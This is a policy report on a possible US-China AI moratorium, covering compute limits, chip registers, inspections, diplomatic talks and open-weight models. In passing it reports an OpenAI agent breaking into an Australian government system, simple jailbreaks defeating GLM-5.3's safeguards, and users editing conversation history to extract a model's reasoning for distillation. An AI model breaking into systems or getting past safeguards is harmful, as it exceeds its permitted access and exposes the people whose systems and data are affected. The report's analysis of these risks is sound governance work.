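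A hidden site of 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in a month, so some violations would almost certainly go undetected. But the same site would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. For the next year or two, undetected projects would mostly be too small to train a new frontier model from scratch, so a short moratorium could tolerate them.

But a developer that already had a frontier model would not need to start from scratch. It could copy the weights to a hidden site of 10,000 chips and train the model further, or run many copies of it to look for better methods. Such a project could be dangerous at a size that satellites might miss, and it becomes more plausible as AI gets better at research. This is another reason to register chips well before any halt begins.

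## Would China join, and would its compliance be believed?

Only the Chinese government could register the chips in Chinese data centres or let foreign inspectors in, so a conditional moratorium needs its consent as well as the consent of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers. The government has not offered to stop frontier development. It angrily rejected Amodei's plan for slowing down, but it objected mostly to his terms. Xi Jinping has also called several times this year for AI to stay under human control.

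### The answer to Amodei

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He considered a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world.

Beijing replied two days later. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's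 personal essay as though it were White House policy. The ministry's treatment of the essay was unfair in September, but by mid-November the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on chips and on computing rented abroad, two of the things Amodei had asked for.

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and interviewed three Chinese researchers about it. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that describing AI as the technology that will determine national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". On that view, Beijing has no reason to treat an offer from Anthropic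 as separate from American policy.

A state newspaper picks experts whose views suit its editorial line, so three similar opinions are little more evidence than one. But Xiang described the essay accurately, and by Stan's account none of the three experts argued against limits on AI in general.

Researchers at Fudan University had raised a broader objection in June, when Anthropic was proposing a joint, verified pause. They argued that major states treat fast AI development as a core security interest and that none is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily. They added that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups also working on it. These arguments would apply equally if China proposed the pause. The last is weaker than it sounds, because few of these groups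 could afford a frontier training run.

The Fudan researchers don't rule out an agreement between governments. They object to corporate initiatives partly because no state enforces them. Three weeks earlier, in an analysis of that month's summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) had described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation between the two countries as promising.

### Chinese support for limits

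The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House in September. He repeated the appeal in Shenzhen in November. Human control is a looser standard than a halt, because a government could claim to meet it while training larger models every month, provided people could still switch them off. Xi's standard fits better with a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which people would by definition do little of the work.

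Some of China's best-known scientists have endorsed a limit of that kind. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, met Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other Western researchers in Beijing. They signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe to build and the public strongly supported it.

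Chinese companies have promised less than a moratorium would require. In Seoul in May 2024, the Beijing developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking either promise, and both predate the agents that alarmed Amodei. They show that limits on AI are a respectable subject in China, but not that any Chinese company would stop development.

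ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security also wants China to move faster in building a system to prevent and manage AI risks. In October the state broadcaster CCTV aired Hinton's argument that the superpowers cooperated against nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that no country wants AI to take over. The Communist Party controls what CCTV shows, so the broadcast suggests that Beijing is at least willing to let people hear the argument.

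China's Foreign Ministry said in September that it was ready to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China would therefore probably resist the second step of Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree on standards among themselves before anyone approaches Beijing.

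### The talks of 2026

The United States and China had discussed AI before this year's talks. According to CCTV, they agreed on a dialogue after a summit in 2023 and held the first session in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 their presidents affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This year's talks began when Trump visited Beijing in May. He and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

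China's commerce ministry counts a session in September as the first dialogue on AI between China and the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the two countries' trade consultations in the United States, so officials discussed AI alongside tariffs.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi called for safeguards that day, which suggests that China's position was different. The summit still produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which will next meet in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' statements match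 almost word for word, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China AI channel, or what each side would tell the other. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that as far as he knew the channel was already running. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

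It is also unclear whether the November session took place. When a reporter asked about the date in October, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. Neither government appears to have announced a session or a result by early December. Officials may have met privately, or counted the leaders' conversation as the session, but the dialogue has produced no public limit on AI development.

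Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not include the phrase. In it, Xi calls for more coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, and Trump lists super intelligence among areas for cooperation. The White House's publicity from the trip included a recap of a Fox News interview, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), but this is not a joint text. Trump's word is therefore the only evidence of an agreement on guardrails, and nobody could check whether either country was keeping to them.

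Bessent claimed, more specifically, that the leaders agreed not to let AI launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other forces, but the Chinese account leaves out this agreement too.

| Meeting | Reported outcome | Whose account? |
|---|---|---|
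| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | China's |
| Trade talks, September | First session of the dialogue | China's commerce ministry |
| Washington, September | Another session due in November; a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | People to decide on major military actions | Bessent's |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | An action plan for stable relations | China's |

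Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that might control or hold back AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A moratorium would be such a rule. Trump was the more explicit opponent at the summit, although people who ask whether China would join tend to assume that the United States would. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

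### How far ahead is the United States?

How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind, while ABC News notes that they are just as capable by some measures, and often cheaper. In early September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" models such as Claude and GPT, which means training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that many AI companies use the technique. A distilled model can match the original on many tests even if its developer doesn't know how to build the next one, so equal test scores would not prove that the American lead had gone. American companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so comparisons of released models may understate the lead.

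The gap in compute is wider. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world's total. That figure excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November rules now restrict.

China is furthest behind in making chips. The best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, the H200, has more memory than the H100 of 2022 but calculates no faster. Bessent said on 20 November that few Chinese orders for the H200 had come in because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, and that these companies were "probably many years behind". He was defending American restrictions at the time and gave no measurements, but Chinese factories still cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

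### Slowing by the length of the lead

In Amodei's plan, the democracies slow down before China has agreed to anything and stay ahead throughout. They can therefore delay development by no more than their lead. If American developers are six months ahead and stop completely while Chinese developers keep up their present pace, the Chinese catch up after six months and then overtake them.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not produce more delay. With a six-month lead, the Americans could work at half speed and stay ahead for twelve months. They would do only six months' work in that time, so they would end up six months behind their original schedule, as they would after a full stop. In general, a leader that is L months ahead and works at a fraction s of its normal speed keeps its lead for L/(1 − s) months. By then it has delayed its progress by L months, whatever s is.

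Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but a lead of six or seven months covers little more than half of one year. The rest has to come from slowing Chinese developers. If they worked at three-quarters of their present pace while American developers were stopped, they would take eight months to close a six-month lead. At half pace they would take a year, and at a quarter of the pace, two years. This is why the same essay asks for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls.

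Chinese progress might slow by itself if American developers stopped, because there would be fewer new methods to copy. This is why a six-month lead lasts a year in Gan's model. The accusations of distillation suggest that copying matters, though nobody knows how much. But the lead could also be shorter than believed. A government that thought it was seven months ahead when it was only three would have to notice its mistake before the fourth month.

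Xiang's complaint is correct here, because this kind of slowdown works only if it ends before China catches up. China would gain some safety from it but have no reason to join, a serious flaw in a plan whose last step needs Chinese cooperation.

### Would a freeze suit Beijing?

A joint moratorium removes this limit, because the follower stops too and both can wait for as long as the agreement holds. But if everyone stopped on the same day, China would remain about seven months behind in models and much further behind in chips. The agreement could let Chinese developers train up to the level at which the Americans had stopped. That would make the terms fairer, but the United States would give up its lead in models, and while the Chinese developers caught up, inspectors would have to supervise work that the agreement banned elsewhere.

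Whether China joins should depend on what it expects to happen without an agreement. If it thinks that compute will decide the race and that its own chips will remain years behind, it should expect the gap to grow and prefer a freeze now to one later. If it thinks it is catching up, it should wait. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that the United States had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. At the same time, Trump was saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If both governments expect to win, they have little to gain from stopping unless they fear losing control of the technology more than they value winning.

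### Chip controls as leverage

Washington is asking China to cooperate on safety while restricting the chips China can buy. Supporters of the controls can argue that the two policies reinforce each other. The controls extend the American lead, which allows more time for a slowdown, and they make a race less attractive to China. They also give Washington a concession to offer, since Chinese developers badly want better chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

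One Cold War precedent is NATO's 1979 decision to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them and on the Soviet SS-20s. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983. It returned in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing both kinds of missile. The pressure seems to have worked, but it took eight years, and talks were suspended for more than a year of that time.

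NATO had also told Moscow what would make the missiles unnecessary. The United States has not said what China would have to do to get the chip controls lifted. Until it does, Chinese officials can reasonably assume that the controls are permanent and that joining a moratorium would not end them. Chinese buyers have also ordered few H200s, which suggests that Washington would have to offer better chips, or chipmaking equipment, to win a serious concession.

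Every chip given to China as compensation would make a later breakout faster. The parties could reduce this danger by delivering chips in stages, only to registered sites, with inspectors present before each delivery. China would gain computing power for hospitals, factories and existing models, and the inspectors would learn where a growing share of its chips were. Beijing might dislike depending on deliveries that Washington could halt at any time.

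### Chip controls as an obstacle

The opposing case is that pressure destroys the trust an agreement needs. The American government wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in ABC News. She added that each country wants to prevent the other from holding a technological chokepoint over it. The timing of the latest restrictions made the distrust worse, because the Commerce Department announced them three days before the Shenzhen summit. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the restrictions threatened a fragile improvement in relations.

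Zhipu's experience also sets a discouraging example. Eight months after the company signed the Seoul pledge, the US government put it on a trade blacklist, saying its research helped modernise China's military. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but other Chinese companies could see that Zhipu's safety commitments had not protected it.

The controls may also make a moratorium harder to check. According to Asia Times, most Chinese commentators think that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China buys fewer chips made in Taiwan and makes more of its own, foreign governments lose the factory records that would help them count its chips.

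A longer American lead could make China less willing to pause, as Roussel and colleagues' model suggests for a follower that is far behind. A weaker rival may therefore not always be easier to bargain with.

Both arguments have some merit, and the controls are already in place, so the practical question is how to use them. Lifting them for nothing in return would shorten the American lead and give away a possible concession. Tightening them before each summit, without saying what would end them, has so far produced a hotline and a dialogue that may not have taken place. Washington could test, at little risk, how much leverage the controls provide by publishing what it would offer in return for a register of Chinese chips.

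### Why each side would doubt the other

American officials have several reasons to doubt a Chinese promise to comply. They accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by improper means, and Bessent says that hackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China. The Chinese government has required developers to register most public chatbots with the internet regulator since August 2023, so it could order a stop and expect companies to obey. But it could also order a company to continue in secret, and a Chinese whistleblower would have little protection.

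Chinese doubts are mainly about the American military. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to use their AI on its classified networks. The Fudan researchers conclude that leading AI work is moving into places outsiders cannot see. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. They argue that a company doing such work has less authority to call for a pause. Anthropic refuses to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers note that these limits mainly protect people in the United States.

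Chinese viewers have heard similar warnings. CCTV retold a CNN report that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that forces were preparing to board it when an officer checked the intelligence. The programme paired the incident with a Pentagon strategy, signed this year, for an "AI-first" force. A Chinese official who believed the Pentagon was moving this fast would doubt that it would stop because a few companies had agreed to stop.

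Beijing could also ask whether an American promise would last. The White House accord is voluntary. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later president could abandon an agreement the Senate had not approved. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 over Russian violations, and American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China. But Washington could hardly claim that it cannot control its companies. In June, after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, the company withdrew them from all its customers.

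### What each side would have to open

A chip register would be the natural first step, but it would be awkward for China. An honest register would include smuggled chips, identifying their owners to American prosecutors and showing which smuggling routes had worked. Owners would therefore have strong reasons to leave those chips out, which would make the register useless for finding a hidden project. The United States would probably have to promise not to seize the chips or use the declarations as evidence. Chinese chip factories, including those that make Huawei's processors, would also have to let inspectors count their output, though China treats that industry as a defence against foreign pressure.

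The United States would have more to disclose than China, because American companies own much more compute, some of it in other countries. It would also have to decide whether to ask for an exemption for classified sites. Even a small exemption would be dangerous. One per cent of the world's chips at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at the rate used throughout this report. China would presumably demand the same exemption for its own military.

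The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a middle way. Both countries belong to it and admit its inspectors to chemical plants. When inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, the convention's "managed access" rules let the government cover equipment, switch off screens and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. No member has yet asked for such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a determined cheat. At a classified data centre, inspectors might count the chips and measure their power use without seeing any data. That would suit a military site that only ran existing models, but commanders would be reluctant to let a rival learn how heavily they were using the chips during a crisis.

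### How much would a clean inspection prove?

Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a two-thirds chance of exposing a hidden Chinese project in any year, and they find nothing in the first. An American official who initially thought China 80% likely to comply should now think it 92% likely. A colleague who started at 20% should rise only to 43%, and would still think cheating more likely than not. After a second year with no findings, that colleague should be at 69%. The same calculation applies to Chinese officials judging American compliance.

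The two Americans would disagree for at least a year about whether to stay in the agreement, despite having seen the same evidence. Better inspections would shorten the disagreement. If inspections had a 90% chance of exposing a hidden project each year, the suspicious official would reach 71% confidence in China's compliance after one clean year instead of two.

Trust built before the moratorium would also help, because each official would start with a higher estimate of the other side's compliance. The incident channel could help build that trust if both governments used it to report their own failures. OpenAI has already had to apologise for an agent that broke into an Australian government system in June. If Beijing promptly reported a similar accident, American officials might believe the report because it would be embarrassing to make. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would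 demand less of each side and so be weaker evidence of its intentions, but it would at least give American and Chinese specialists a common way to describe a dangerous model.

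## What happens to open-weight models outside the agreement?

Some capable models would remain beyond anyone's control even if both the United States and China joined the agreement, because their weights are already public. Anthropic could withdraw its two newest models from every customer in June, but Moonshot, a Beijing company, could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November.

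People often confuse this problem with two others: developers outside the agreement may keep releasing better models, and users may improve a released model with some extra training. A government can stop a company from making its next model even though it cannot undo the last release. Extra training is harder to control because small amounts leave no trace and only large amounts need a data centre.

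### How far behind are open-weight models?

The latest measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released. The figure grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

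Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This estimate counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. The choice of tests matters even more. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do this more than makers of closed ones.

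The trend is also unclear. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at release, further behind than Kimi K3 was this July. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can fairly compare models released years apart. It adds that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do much of the coding that built Anthropic's business.

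Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert instead expects open models to stay in "perpetual catch-up", and warns that a single number hides which abilities lag.

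Hacking ability matters most for misuse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the two models on three simulated computer networks. Kimi's weights appeared about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the top of the July range.

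Anyone planning a moratorium should assume that open-weight models lag three to ten months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability, and somewhat more if the comparison includes unreleased models.

### Who makes them?

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) are in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are in Hangzhou. Amazon leads in the United States. OpenAI and Google have released open models too, but keep their best ones closed. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Mozilla reports that in August, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

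Only a few companies can make a new open-weight model near the frontier, and most of them are under the Chinese government's authority, so whether they stay outside an agreement depends largely on whether China does.

### How they keep up, and what happens when the leaders stop

Open-weight developers advance partly through training on their own chips and data. They also use methods that other researchers publish, and some distil stronger models.

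To distil a model, a developer collects the model's answers to many questions, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This is much cheaper than learning by trial and error, because every example shows a good solution. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their rules on using their models' outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*.

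If the leaders stopped training, each of these sources of progress would be affected differently. Distillation could continue because the leaders would still sell access to their last models, but those models would no longer improve. A model trained only to imitate another model's answers can approach that model's level but is unlikely to surpass it.

Work that a computer can check is an exception. Suppose the teacher solves a hard programming problem one time in ten. In twenty independent attempts, the teacher has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once. A developer that keeps only the correct solutions and trains on them may get a student that solves such problems more reliably than the teacher did. The attempts would run on the teacher's chips as ordinary paid use, so they would not count toward a limit on training. Much AI research is programming, so this exception could matter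 a great deal.

If the leading developers also stopped their research, fewer new methods would be published, but academics and open developers would still produce some. An open developer could also train its own models without relying on the leaders, and could overtake them by doing so.

Suppose an open developer is four months behind and gets half its speed from copying the leading developers' models. It could still match their last models in about four months, because those models would remain available to copy. After that it would have nothing newer to copy, so it would advance at half its current speed. It would eventually take the lead unless the agreement also limited its training.

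### Can a compute limit reach the makers?

A limit on training compute can stop open-weight models if it is low enough. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. All three came out between December 2025 and January 2026. The limit of 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have stopped all three, but a limit of 10^25 would not have stopped any. Epoch AI's much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, so a limit based on how much compute American companies use could stop those companies' models while leaving their open-weight competitors free to continue.

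Open developers use less compute partly because of how they build their models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so it needed a tenth of the compute of the trillion-weight example at the start of this report. Even so, at the rate used throughout this report, 10,000 H100s would take 17 days to do that much training, 1,000 would take five and a half months, and the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take 29 years. A company would need a cluster too large for an office, and the chip register would reveal it whether the developer was open or closed.

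The largest open models also need a lot of hardware just to run. Tunguz, an investor, gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and at half a byte each they would fill 18. Both counts are above the treaty's 16-chip threshold, though newer chips with more memory could bring the model below it. Smaller models are easier to run undetected. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

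### How much does further training add?

Developers who build on a released model skip the most expensive part of the work. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both kept training models they had already published, and their results suggest what others could do with the same weights. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute and its capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. The extra compute is the difference between the estimates for the published model and its further-trained version.

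| Starting model | Later model | Extra compute (FLOP) | Score before and after | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7 × 10^23 | 133 → 142 | 20 days | 3 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 × 10^23 | 133 → 146 | 26 days | 4 years |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 141 → 148 | 12 weeks | 14 years |

DeepSeek raised V3's score by 13 points in about a year, using little more than a quarter of the compute the original model took. Closed models led open ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026. If someone repeated DeepSeek's gain with today's best open model, it would probably pass today's closed frontier without anyone pre-training a new model. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because DeepSeek had skilled staff, better methods became available during the year, and progress may get harder at higher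 scores. Some of the gain may also reflect training aimed at public tests.

Gains in a narrow skill can take far less compute. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems, with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 FLOP. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it generate more reasoning before answering. The draft treaty would not have required approval for this training, because it used a thousandth of the compute at which approval is needed.

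A moratorium therefore needs to treat broad and narrow improvements to open-weight models differently. DeepSeek's work on V3 used about nine times the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors who could find clusters of 1,000 chips would have a chance of stopping a similar project. They would have almost no chance of stopping someone from removing a model's safeguards or training it for one kind of task. A moratorium that limited only new pre-training would not cover either kind of improvement.

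### Do open models make a moratorium pointless?

Open-weight models would undermine a moratorium meant to keep present abilities out of the wrong hands, because a halt in training would not remove copies people have already downloaded. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

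Existing open-weight models do not make a frontier moratorium useless, because its purpose is to prevent models more dangerous than any that exist. Copying a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro does not produce a more dangerous one. Someone would have to train a new model, and the agreement would monitor the large clusters needed for that.

The case that open-weight models weaken a moratorium is stronger for hidden projects, because any cheating government could start from a downloaded model only a few months behind the frontier. If open models became able to do most AI research by themselves, anyone with enough chips could start with that capability. Every open release before a moratorium would make a later breakout easier, so starting the moratorium early matters more when good open models exist.

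### Three possible remedies

The most effective remedy is to bring the open developers into the agreement. There are few of them, and a limit on compute would bind them just as it would closed companies. They could still publish models below the limit. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies publish weights because it attracts investors, staff and customers, and because companies short of chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. A moratorium would free their training chips to serve paying customers, which would weaken one reason for giving the weights away.

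Another remedy is to limit releases above a set level of capability, whether or not training stops. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The moment before publication is an obvious one, because nobody can undo a release that turns out to be a mistake, whereas wrongly refusing one just delays it. This is a good reason to require tests before release. The testers should remove the model's safeguards and train it further, since some of its users will do both.

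A moratorium could have a simple rule that nobody may publish a model more dangerous than the best one already public. Applying it would require only comparing two models, not deciding how much danger is acceptable in general. However, American courts might object on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

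The remaining option is to accept that users will improve released models, and to stop frontier training early enough to leave a margin for those improvements. If the parties thought a score of 170 on Epoch AI's index was dangerous and expected users to add 13 points to a released model, they would have to keep open models below 157. They would also have to strengthen defences against what people can already do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, but five months after the project began, Fasano and colleagues announced that comparable models had arrived.

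That head start helps only if fixes reach users quickly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack a browser from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. A moratorium would help defenders because they could prepare for the leading developers' last models without expecting stronger ones. But if open developers could still catch up with those models, defenders would have only a few months before everyone had the same abilities without safeguards.

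The three remedies work best together. Membership in the agreement covers the next large model, release limits cover powerful models trained within the compute limit, and only better defences protect against copies already in circulation.

### What Washington and Beijing allow

Neither government is close to restricting open release in general. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the administration would leave open models out of its voluntary testing programme. According to Xinhua, the exemption covers American open models, though officials may review them later if their abilities increase sharply. Open models cannot be withdrawn once released, unlike the models the programme tests.

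*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes a July letter in which companies argued that restrictions would weaken competition and send users to Chinese systems. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had also not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. It relied on technical defences, bans on official purchases, and support for American open models.

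In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source but also guard against losing control of AI. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

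In October, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI (商务部, 2026). 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the list covers models with more than two trillion weights. Kimi K3 exceeds that size, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry's spokesperson said that future open releases would get licences almost as soon as developers applied. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a stricter rule that would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

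The draft favours openness for now, but it would also give Beijing an easy way to enforce a moratorium. If developers must apply before publishing a large model, officials can stop approving the applications.

### The case for openness

Anyone can run an open model on their own machines, without sending private data to a company or depending on its prices. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. AISI is worried about open models' hacking ability but lists private hosting, collaboration and some kinds of safety research among their benefits. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Their scrutiny is limited because none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with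 the full account of training data that its definition of open source requires.

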